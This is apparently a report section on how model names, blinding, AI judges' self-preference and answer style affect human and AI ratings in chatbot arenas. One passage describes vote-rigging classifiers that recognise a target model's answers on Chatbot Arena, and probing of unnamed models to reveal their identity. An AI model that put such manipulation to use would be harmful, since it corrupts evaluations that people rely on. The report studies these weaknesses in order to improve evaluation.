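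I would not read this as proof that the label stopped mattering, and the paper itself gives grounds for caution.

With 28 people, the study could not reliably detect effects smaller than medium-sized. The questions also changed. Before each round, just after reading how clever a mouse was, students predicted how they would do with it compared with the other mice. Afterwards, they rated effort and ease of use without being asked to compare mice. Part of the effect may have disappeared because the later questions were less likely to detect it.

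In the interviews, most students said they had noticed some AI support, and described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster". A few wondered whether they had improved with practice. Online impressions of a new model are more like these interviews than like a standard questionnaire, so they may reflect an expectation effect that careful scales would miss.

Earlier placebo experiments with AI gave mixed results, as von Felten and colleagues recount. In one by Kosch and colleagues, people who believed that an AI was adapting a task to them expected to do better and afterward rated their performance higher, although they did no better. Other experimenters found that people did react faster with a sham AI. Feedback may explain some of the difference. People using a mouse see at once whether a click has landed, but people solving a word puzzle can't easily tell whether they would have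 done worse without help. If so, a model's reputation should affect its ratings less when people run its code than when they read its advice. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the feedback.

### When the alternative is a person

The word "AI" made a mouse sound better. It tends to make a written answer sound worse when the alternative is a human expert. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, a different team from the one behind the 1,260-person experiments, asked 40 people without medical training how far they trusted answers to health questions. Professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o had written the others. The researchers labelled each answer as human or AI, sometimes falsely, and nobody saw the same answer under both labels. These were the average trust scores, out of 5:

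| Real source | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Labelling an answer as human raised its trust rating by about 0.13 points on average. Who actually wrote the answer made a larger difference, with GPT-4o's rated 0.23 points higher than the professionals'. When both were labelled honestly, GPT-4o's answers still scored slightly higher, at 3.78 against 3.67. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to match the professionals' length and format, so padding is unlikely to explain its higher ratings. But these readers could not check the medical content, so their trust doesn't show that GPT-4o's answers were more accurate.

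Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it identified the answer as human-written, and at the answer itself more often when it was labeled as AI-written. This fits the idea that low expectations make people read more critically, though looking at the answer more often doesn't prove that anyone was checking facts. All eight language models that the researchers tested as judges also gave higher trust scores to answers labeled as human-written, so developers who replace human raters with models still need to hide the labels.

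*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov et al., 2025) found that, on popular questions, people tended to prefer the AI's answers, but this preference weakened when they knew the source.

A general distrust of AI matters a good deal when someone compares a chatbot with a doctor, but much less when they compare two chatbots, because it counts against both. If the old model and the new one each lose 0.13 points, their order stays the same. The discount could still lower the rating of a model judged alone, or lead an arena visitor to reject both answers. A belief that the new model is the flagship and the old one is outdated favours only the new model, so it doesn't cancel out. Evidence that people mark down AI writing is therefore no reason to think that they also mark down the newest model when they can see its name.

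## What hiding the model's name removes and what it leaves

Researchers can find out how much of a new model's lead comes from its name by hiding the name and seeing how much of the lead remains. With the name off the screen, raters can still learn or guess it in other ways, and the comparison can be unfair even if nobody guesses.

### From an answer to a blind vote

If the people running the test don't remove the models' names from the answers, the whole expectation effect enters the ratings. If they remove the names too late, some of it can still enter. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants rated answers from ten models in spreadsheets that left out the models' names, but each participant had earlier put all 62 questions to all ten models. Someone who remembered a striking answer might also remember which model gave it, so it is safer to have one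 group collect the answers and another rate them.

Raters can also be influenced by information other than the model's name, so the people who checked GPT-5's scores in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not see those scores. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), the judges were AI models that did not know which model had written each answer, but their instructions included the average score that people had achieved on each item. An audit concluded that including these averages raised the judges' scores and made a later comparison with the same averages partly circular. The researchers then had the judges rescore the same answers without the averages.

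Next, software decides at random which answer appears on the left. Suppose that 10% of voters always pick the left-hand answer and the rest split evenly. A model that always appears on the left would get 55% of the votes against an identical copy. With random placement, those voters still pick the left-hand answer, but the benefit is spread evenly between the two models. Answer order also affects AI judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which order alone could make weaker models beat stronger ones.

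Both answers should also arrive in the same window after the same delay. If one model replies at once and the other takes 40 seconds, a regular user may recognise the slow one, and an impatient user may mark it down. The software can hold back the faster answer until both are ready. This hides a real advantage of the faster model, so the testers should measure speed separately.

The interface can have a large effect on a judge's marks. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to mark an economics exam answer from 0 to 10. The same text got an average mark of 3.6 when he sent it through one service, 5.6 when he sent it through another tool, and 4.8 when he uploaded it as a file. The test used only one document and an AI judge, but a company that tested two models in two different apps could easily mistake an effect like this for a difference between the models.

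The testers must also stop the models from identifying themselves. They can instruct the models not to, but a voter can still ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena in which researchers asked unnamed models who they were and who had trained them. They identified 64 models that companies were testing privately and failed to identify 14 others. They chose this question partly because the site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so their own votes would not affect the ranking.

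If the testers keep votes cast after a model names itself, the blind test includes votes from people who knew which model they were judging. Discarding those votes creates a smaller problem. Models may be most likely to name themselves in conversations about AI, for example, and those conversations would then be missing from the results. If one model loses far more votes than the other, the remaining votes may no longer come from comparable conversations.

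### Splitting a sighted gap

A blind test removes the label. Researchers can also keep the labels and switch them, so that some raters see the old model under the new model's name and others see the reverse. Together with the two honest labels, this gives four combinations. These ratings out of 10 are invented:

| | Labelled "old" | Labelled "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| New model | 5.5 | 6.1 |

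An ordinary sighted test gives only two of these scores, 5.0 and 6.1, which differ by 1.1 points. In the full table, replacing the old model with the new one adds 0.5 points under either name, and replacing the old name with the new one adds 0.6 points for either model. The name therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the sighted gap.

The two parts add up exactly only when the label has the same effect on both models. If the new model scored 5.8 instead of 6.1 under its own name, the "new" label would add 0.6 to the old model's score but only 0.3 to the new model's, and the new model's advantage would shrink from 0.5 under the "old" label to 0.2 under the "new" one. Statisticians call this an interaction. The loudspeaker experiment is a reason to look for one, because listeners who could see the brands barely responded to changes in the sound. But detecting an interaction takes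 about four times as many raters as detecting a label effect of the same size, so a small study that finds no interaction is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

A simpler design compares a test that shows the models' names with a blind one. If the gap between the two models' ratings is 1.1 points with names and 0.5 without, the names account for 0.6. Adding a blind condition to the four combinations of model and label shows how much each label raises or lowers a rating. If the old model scored 5.2 without a label, 5.6 when labeled "new" and 5.0 when labeled "old", the "new" label would add 0.4 and the "old" label would subtract 0.2.

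Raters who see the switched labels have less reason to guess which model they are judging than raters who see no labels. But they have to believe the labels, and someone who uses both models every day may not.

Whichever design the researchers choose, the 0.5 points credited to the new model include the effect of its style as well as its capability, so they may come from better reasoning or only from better headings.

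### Judges whose labels can be switched exactly

Researchers can give an AI judge the same text many times and change only the label, because each request can start a new conversation with no memory of the last. A person who has already read an answer under one label can't read it afresh under another.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a two-by-two experiment with ten language models. To remove writing style, they had each model pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences instead of writing a story. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Each set was labeled as either the judge's own selection or another language model's, and the label was correct in half the cases.

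| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points, and the true source changed them by only 0.02. The small effect of the true source was expected, because the researchers had paired selections that the judge scored about equally when blind. It confirms that the pairs were well matched, so the label must have caused the 0.43-point difference. Six of the ten judges both raised their blind scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

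A label can lower scores as well as raise them. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the judges' scores for novelty but lowered those for feasibility. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with statements on public issues. Agreement averaged above 90% when the source was hidden, and three of the four models agreed slightly less when told they had written the statement themselves.

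Real brand names can have larger effects. Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for ten titles. Each model then judged all the posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Claude chose its own posts as best 47% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18% when the same posts carried Gemini's name. Across all judges, false labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of the posts' coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12.

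The votes probably moved further than the ratings because a vote has only one winner. If three posts are almost equally good, a small shift in preference can turn first place into last. The researchers also switched all three labels at once. When Claude's posts were labeled "Gemini", ChatGPT's were labeled "Claude", so the fall to 18% combines any penalty for the "Gemini" label with any bonus for the "Claude" label. Ten titles are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

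Popov found much smaller average effects in newer models. He put a name such as Claude, Gemini or Sergey in the filename of four texts he had written. The names typically changed the scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but the effects on individual texts were sometimes larger and went in both directions. When the filename credited Claude instead of a rival, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher and a book extract 0.56 points lower.

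### Why self-preference can survive blinding

Hiding the names did not make AI judges fair to their rivals in one medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked the eight answers to each question from first to eighth, with the names hidden.

A judge that puts its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

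$$\text{Self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}.$$

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the self-preference is 2. This measure corrects for how good the other judges think the answer is. The weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, ranked its own answer above a rival's only 19% of the time, but it still ranked its answers 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a rival's 99% of the time, but its self-preference was only 0.97 because the other judges mostly agreed that its answers were the best.

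All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The researchers repeated the rankings for 200 of the questions with the models' names visible. On those questions, self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible, so hiding the names didn't reduce it.

This doesn't contradict the large label effects that Saraf and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The medical study compared how a model ranks its own answers with how the other judges rank them, which cancels out any reputation that all the judges share. Suppose Claude ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it third. If seeing the name "Claude" makes every judge move the answer up one place, Claude benefits from its name, but the gap is still one place. Much of the label effect in the blog experiment came from this kind of shared reputation.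 In that experiment, too, the average share of votes that judges gave their own posts fell when they saw the true names, from 47% to 39%, mainly because Gemini stopped voting for itself.

The medical study also used only true names. Its judges may already have favoured something in their own answers, so that a correct name added little. A false name might have changed the rankings much more.

Any self-preference that persists without names must come from the text. Popov measured the effects of the text and the name in a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts, and the text had the larger effect on all three judges' scores. Under a neutral filename, the GPT judge scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its strictness and the writing model's general quality. The Gemini judge scored its own family's texts 0.55 higher, while the Claude judge scored its own family's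 0.28 lower. Putting the judge's own family name on those texts instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini.

Writing style may be part of the explanation. Chae and colleagues replaced prose with lists of ready-made story elements and found no blind self-preference after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. But the judges in the medical study may also share their own model's ideas about medicine, including its mistakes. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their review by human doctors, so it isn't clear yet whether a model's own judge or the other seven came closer to the right ranking.

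Human raters may respond to model names quite differently from AI judges. They aren't judging their own answers, although someone who talks to one chatbot every day might come to prefer its manner. People and AI judges both trusted health answers more when they were labelled as human, so some labels can affect both in the same direction. But that is no reason to expect a model's name to shift people's votes by 50 points, or towards the same brands.

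### Recognising a model by its writing

Blinding can also fail because a model can be identified from its writing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program on thousands of answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The program identified which of the five had written a new answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 89% of the time when the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so word choice carries much of the signal. When they replaced all the text with a placeholder and kept only the formatting, it was right 73% of the time.

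Such programs also work on arena answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes one that recognised between 22 and 30 answers in each batch of 30 real answers from the site, depending on the model and the kind of question. Someone could use it to vote for a favourite model whenever its answers appear. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) points out that a cheat only needs to tell whether an answer came from one target model. Anyone who can use that model directly can collect as many examples of its writing as they like.

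By late 2026, a chatbot could do much of this without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single story, news article or opinion piece, with no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually suggested an older model from the same company.

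That is fairly good news for tests of a new model against its predecessor, because knowing that both answers came from OpenAI doesn't help a voter tell which version wrote which. Versions are harder to tell apart even for a trained program. Sun and colleagues' program was right 59.8% of the time on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Still, Fable 5.2 did much better on models from before mid-2025, naming 64% of them exactly, which suggests that it did worse on newer models mainly because it lacked examples of them. A person who has used the new model for a week has seen such examples.

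There is much less evidence on whether people can recognise models. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* mentions in passing that the researchers who built the 97% program tried the task themselves, choosing between only two models. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they knew far more about the models' habits than most voters do.

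Other experiments asked people whether a human or an AI wrote a text, which is easier than telling two AI models apart if human and AI writing differ more than the two models' writing does. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer) found that the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell the difference in news texts. Practice seems to help a great deal, and the people who vote in arenas or argue online about new releases have probably had plenty of it.

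If voters can guess the models' names better than chance, part of the expectation effect returns. In the invented example from the start of this report, a slightly worse new model won 65% of votes with names shown and 52% with names hidden. Suppose that 65% of voters guess the hidden names correctly, 35% get them the wrong way round, and all of them trust their guess as much as a printed label. The new model then wins 56% of votes. Hiding the names has still removed most of the error, but the worse model wins by a wider margin than it would if voters couldn't guess the names.

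### Bang's blinding index

Medical researchers can check for this problem by asking patients which treatment they think they received. They then often summarise the answers with Bang's blinding index, introduced in 2004:

$$\text{Index} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}.$$

Suppose 100 people rate answers from a new model. When asked which model wrote them, 60 name the right model, 20 name the wrong one and 20 say they don't know. The index subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones to cancel out lucky guesses, which gives (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.40. One way to read this is that 40 raters recognised the model, 40 guessed and split evenly between right and wrong, and 20 didn't know.

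An index of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, 1 means everyone guessed right, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives two rules of thumb for good blinding, a strict limit of 0.2 and a looser one of 0.3. With 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval around 0.40 runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so the index for this test is above the strict limit and probably above the looser one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers' 60% to 70% corresponds to an index between 0.2 and 0.4.

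Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also calculated the index for the ten violin soloists. It was −0.09 for the new violins and 0.14 for the old ones. Both estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with the conclusion that the players couldn't tell new violins from old ones.

Each group has its own index because a single one can mislead. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who received the sham treatment. The treated group's index was 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, therefore prefer to compare the groups directly. They subtract the share of the sham group that guessed "real" (90%) from the share of the treated group that did (100%), which gives 0.10. Raters' guesses about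 AI models could mislead in the same way if raters assume that any good answer comes from the newest model.

"Don't know" is also an unreliable answer. Petroff and colleagues describe a heart trial in which 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another, probably because the staff asked the question differently. The researchers would rather make everyone guess.

It is harder to choose when to ask for a guess in AI tests than in medical trials. Doctors can ask patients soon after treatment, before it has had time to work, so that patients don't guess "real drug" because they feel better. Raters, however, have to read an answer before they can judge it. If the new model really is better, some raters will correctly guess which model it is from the quality of its answers, and the index will rise even if nothing else identified the model. Asking for the guess after the rating keeps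 the question from influencing the rating. Asking raters to explain their guesses would also help separate guesses based on quality ("it solved the problem") from those based on style ("it always uses that kind of heading").

A few AI evaluations have checked whether raters could guess the source, though mostly between AI and human work. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read counselling transcripts and judged whether the therapist was an AI. They were right 56% of the time. The paper compares this with a chance level of 67%, the score from answering "AI" every time. It is more useful to compare how often the experts said "AI" for each group, which was 51% for the human transcripts and 57% and 60% for those from the two AI models. Petroff's method gives a blinding index of 0.06 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so the blinding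 worked well.

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) also tested whether people who could tell AI answers from a therapist's rated them differently. The ability to tell them apart did not significantly predict the ratings. This is the result that matters most for a blind test, since recognizing the source does no harm if it doesn't change the ratings.

Comparisons of language models do not seem to report Bang's index or any similar measure of blinding. Most medical trials don't measure the quality of their blinding either, according to Petroff and colleagues. An arena could check its blinding by asking one extra question after a small sample of votes.

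### The price of plain text

Testers may remove formatting because it might help voters recognise a model, as one site for blind votes on GPT-4o and GPT-5 did. This makes recognition harder, but perhaps not by much. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to answer in plain text, their program's accuracy at recognising them fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. People may depend more on visible formatting than a program does, but nobody tested this in these studies.

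Many of the remaining clues are in tone and phrasing rather than formatting. The models that Desai and colleagues tested as detectors described Claude's writing as dryly witty, GPT's as cautious and aphoristic, and Gemini's as clichéd. A filter can standardise quotation marks and dashes, but it would have to rewrite the answer to remove wit or caution.

Testers can ask another model to rewrite the answers in a common style, as Chae and colleagues did when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite all their research proposals. But rewriting doesn't hide everything. Sun and colleagues' program still identified which model had written about 91% of chatbot answers after another model had paraphrased them. A rewriter can also correct a mistake or add one, and raters then judge its changes along with the original answer. Identification may get harder when a model contributes less of the text. In *Beyond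 Via* (2026), models only polished existing academic abstracts, and a program choosing among four models was right about 60% of the time.

The larger objection is that stripping the formatting changes the product, since customers get a chatbot's tables, headings and code blocks along with its reasoning. If the new model is better mainly because it puts a comparison into a clear table, a plain-text test will miss the improvement. The test may even rank the better model lower, because a model that normally relies on tables may write clumsy paragraphs when told not to use them, and the test then measures how well each model writes under an unusual instruction.

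Testers who can collect more votes can run the blind test both with normal formatting and in plain text. Suppose the new model wins 60% of votes with its normal formatting and 53% in plain text. Voters may have liked the formatting, or they may have recognised the model by it and voted for its reputation. Testers can check for recognition by asking voters in both versions to guess which model is which. If the guesses are equally bad in both, recognition can't explain the difference. The new model must then have won the extra votes because of the formatting itself, whether it made the answers more useful or only made them look better.

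## How length, formatting and tone shift votes

Instead of stripping the formatting from answers, testers can use style control, which estimates how strongly features such as length and headings are associated with winning and subtracts that advantage from each model's score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang brought this correction to Chatbot Arena in August 2024 with *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high while Claude ranked lower than users' anecdotes suggested it should.

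### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths. Li and colleagues added a term for each of four style features:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{standardise}\!\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right).$$

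As before, β*<sub>A</sub>* and β*<sub>B</sub>* are the two models' strengths and σ is the logistic function. *k* stands for one of four features: the answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words), its number of headers, its number of bold phrases and its number of list items. The amounts of feature *k* in A's and B's answers are *f<sub>k,A</sub>* and *f<sub>k,B</sub>*. "Standardise" means rescaling the differences to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all battles. The result is *z<sub>k</sub>*, and the style coefficient γ*<sub>k</sub>* measures how strongly *z<sub>k</sub>* is associated with winning.

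Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length because a 20-token gap matters more between short answers than long ones. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

In an invented example, two equally strong models answer a question in 600 and 400 tokens, so the fraction is (600 − 400) / (600 + 400) = 0.2. For simplicity, the example skips the standardising step and assumes a length coefficient of 1. The longer answer then wins σ(0.2), or 55%, of the votes. If the lengths are always like this, an ordinary ranking puts the wordier model about 35 points ahead, since 400 × 0.2 / ln 10 is 34.7. Style control attributes those 35 points to length and gives both models the same score.

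The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength only because the relative length of the answers varies between battles. A wordy model sometimes writes the shorter answer, and if it does worse in those battles, the votes suggest that length matters. If one model's answers were always 50% longer than the other's, votes between those two could not separate the causes. The regression would have to rely on votes between other pairs, which it can do because it uses the same four coefficients for every model.

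### What moved in 2024

The original version of LMSYS's post *Does style matter?* gives coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. These apply to standardised differences, so they aren't comparable with the 1 in the illustration. If two models are equally strong, a length difference of one standard deviation gives the longer answer 56% of the votes, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points. The same difference in lists gives the answer with more lists 51%. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the effects of Markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists) were "second order".

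But long answers tend to contain more lists, and the regression has to divide the credit between them. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. These are some of the changes in rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
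| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first under every adjustment. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when LMSYS adjusted only for Markdown and two when it adjusted only for length, which is odd if Markdown matters less than length. A feature's coefficient shows how much it matters in a typical battle, but a model's rank also depends on how unusual its formatting is and how many rivals have nearly the same score.

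Claude's higher rankings matched the anecdotes that Li and colleagues started from. This is weak support for the method, because people who praise Claude from daily use know which model they are using.

### Tone and emoji

In 2025 Arena added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the regression. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

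Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates don't adjust for which model wrote the answer. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, their strength explains part of the 64%. Arena's regression does adjust for the model, and positive tone was still associated with winning, even when Arena left formatting out of the regression.

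Very negative answers also did surprisingly well, beating neutral answers 54% of the time and merely negative ones 65%. Arena suggests that some users had asked the chatbots to "roast" them and voted for the one that did it properly. In those conversations the user requested the harsh tone, so adjusting for tone would deny a model credit for following instructions.

A friendly tone is also different from flattery. Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 votes from a public release of Arena's data, using 11 simple measures of each answer's text. His flattery score did not predict the winner (*p* = 0.72). With so many votes, this result rules out a large average effect of whatever the score measured. But a score based on wording could easily miss a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, which is the more worrying kind of sycophancy.

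### What the default ranking adjusts for now

Style control was optional until May 2025, when it became the default. In October 2026, *RSI Arena* still used the original four features for its own version of the method. The default score therefore still appears to include the effects of tone and emoji, although Arena said in 2025 that it would soon offer the extended control in every category.

The default doesn't apply to every ranking. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that it would return the ranking for models that search the web to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there. The past rankings Arena released in 2026 included versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but no style-controlled versions for web development, images and video.

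In May 2026 Arena used the same technique on two biases unrelated to Markdown, adding a term for each. The biases appeared in battles between two randomly chosen models, which Arena had begun to insert into a tenth of ordinary one-model chats. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat.

The company advantage could have several causes. Models may be better at continuing a conversation that another model from the same company began. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, found in that year's data that two Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. Voters may also like a consistent manner, or they may recognise the model they were just talking to. If they recognise it, the vote is not fully blind, and the new term corrects for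 that.

### Larger effects in newer votes

In raw vote counts from two blind arenas, the longer answer usually won. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside the company's own chat application, where an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors compared the results. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a winner and a difference in length. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

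These percentages are not the effect of length alone. Some of the chatbots in *RSI Arena* were poor, and the poor ones often wrote very little. More than a fifth of the answers from the lowest-rated chatbot had fewer than 150 characters, about the length of this sentence and the one before it cut in half. Once the regression adjusts for which chatbot wrote the answer and for its formatting, the length coefficient is modest:

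| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the coefficients for individual features are very uncertain. The 95% interval for length in the first round, for example, runs from −0.04 to 0.37. The estimates are too imprecise to show that voters stopped preferring bold text within two weeks. The combined effect of the four features is steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four would win 66% of votes against an equally strong model in the first round and 67% in the second, compared with 58% in the 2024 data. The comparison with 2024 is rough because a standard deviation covers a different range of answers in each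 data set.

Without style control, the version of the chatbot that NVIDIA had trained itself came top with 1,182 points, ahead of the best agent-trained version with 1,161. Style control brought them level, at 1,094 and 1,095 respectively.

The French arena has far more votes. Zilinskas and colleagues measured differences in raw counts instead of Li's fractions, so their coefficients aren't comparable with those in the table, but they can be converted to vote shares. In a regression with formatting, length and several measures of language, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% share of the vote to 52.6%. For length, the increase in odds was 8%. Headers and emoji had smaller associations, and lists had no detectable effect of their own.

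The strongest positive association was with word variety, which Arena's default leaves out. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, so an answer that repeats words scores low. An increase of one standard deviation in variety went with 17% higher odds of winning the vote. Precise technical terms would also raise the score, so they don't interpret this as a taste for rich vocabulary.

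Effects of this size barely help predict individual votes. Adding length and language to the formatting regression raised the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%. But small effects can still reorder a ranking in which many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS-120B fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

### The same votes with two explanations

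In the earlier example, with answers of 600 and 400 tokens, style control ranks the two models as equal. That is correct if the extra 200 tokens are padding. But if they contain a step that the shorter answer left out, and 55% of voters prefer the longer answer for that reason, the tie is wrong. The votes, lengths and coefficient are the same in both cases, so the regression still removes the 35-point lead, even though it came from better answers.

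Li and colleagues acknowledged this problem from the start. Their example was a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Collecting more votes wouldn't help distinguish useful reasoning from padding.

Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to arrive, and suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But slow models often do reason more before they answer, and Scale AI found that this helped on its harder questions. When it adjusted for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning had improved some answers, the adjustment removed credit for that improvement along with any credit the model got just for seeming careful.

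Several results suggest that longer answers win partly because of their substance. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6% when they were long. One would expect this if the first extra paragraph often adds something useful and the tenth rarely does. A single length coefficient for all battles averages the effects for short and long answers.

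In *RSI Arena*, the chatbot that was initially rated lowest went from a typical answer of 61 tokens to one of 508 after its agent saw the votes and trained it further. Its style-controlled score rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's version to 35 below. Either the longer answers were more useful or the style control didn't remove all of the effect of length, and we can't tell which from the votes. Another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length, so longer answers don't explain every gain.

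Liu tried to separate style from quality by looking at close contests, between models whose overall win rates differed by no more than five percentage points. He measured how often a program ranked a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one, where guessing gives 50%. Using style features, the program scored 65.6% across all battles and 58.5% in close contests. Using the models' overall win rates instead, it scored 53% in close contests. He concludes that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant", where formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models.

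That goes too far. Liu picked pairs with similar win rates, so win rates were bound to predict little within them. The style features also describe the particular answers being compared. If one of two equally good models happens to give a fuller answer, its word count will be higher and it may deserve to win. And 58.5% leaves much to be explained by other factors. Liu's more useful result is that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in close contests, which suggests that word count had mostly been a proxy for model strength.

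### Does the adjusted ranking track capability better?

Zilinskas and colleagues used seven benchmarks to test whether adjusting an arena's ranking for formatting brings it closer to tests with answer keys, as it should if formatting is mostly a distraction. In their main comparison, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the correlation fell instead. For the 38 models that appeared in both rankings, it was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language.

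Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. This is limited evidence, because many of the same models appear in several of the tests and each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the adjusted ranking is the true one.

Style control looks better in a few famous cases. On the French arena's website in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Most people who follow AI would find the style-controlled ranking more believable, but they would be judging by reputation. Neither model was among the 38, so the comparison can't show whether style control corrected their rankings.

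Even if the adjustment for the four standard features were perfect, β would still reflect humour, warmth, confident wording and word choice as well as capability.

### Rewriting the answer

The experiments that Zilinskas and colleagues call for could help distinguish between the two explanations of the 600-token answer, because people would choose between two versions with the same facts and mistakes.

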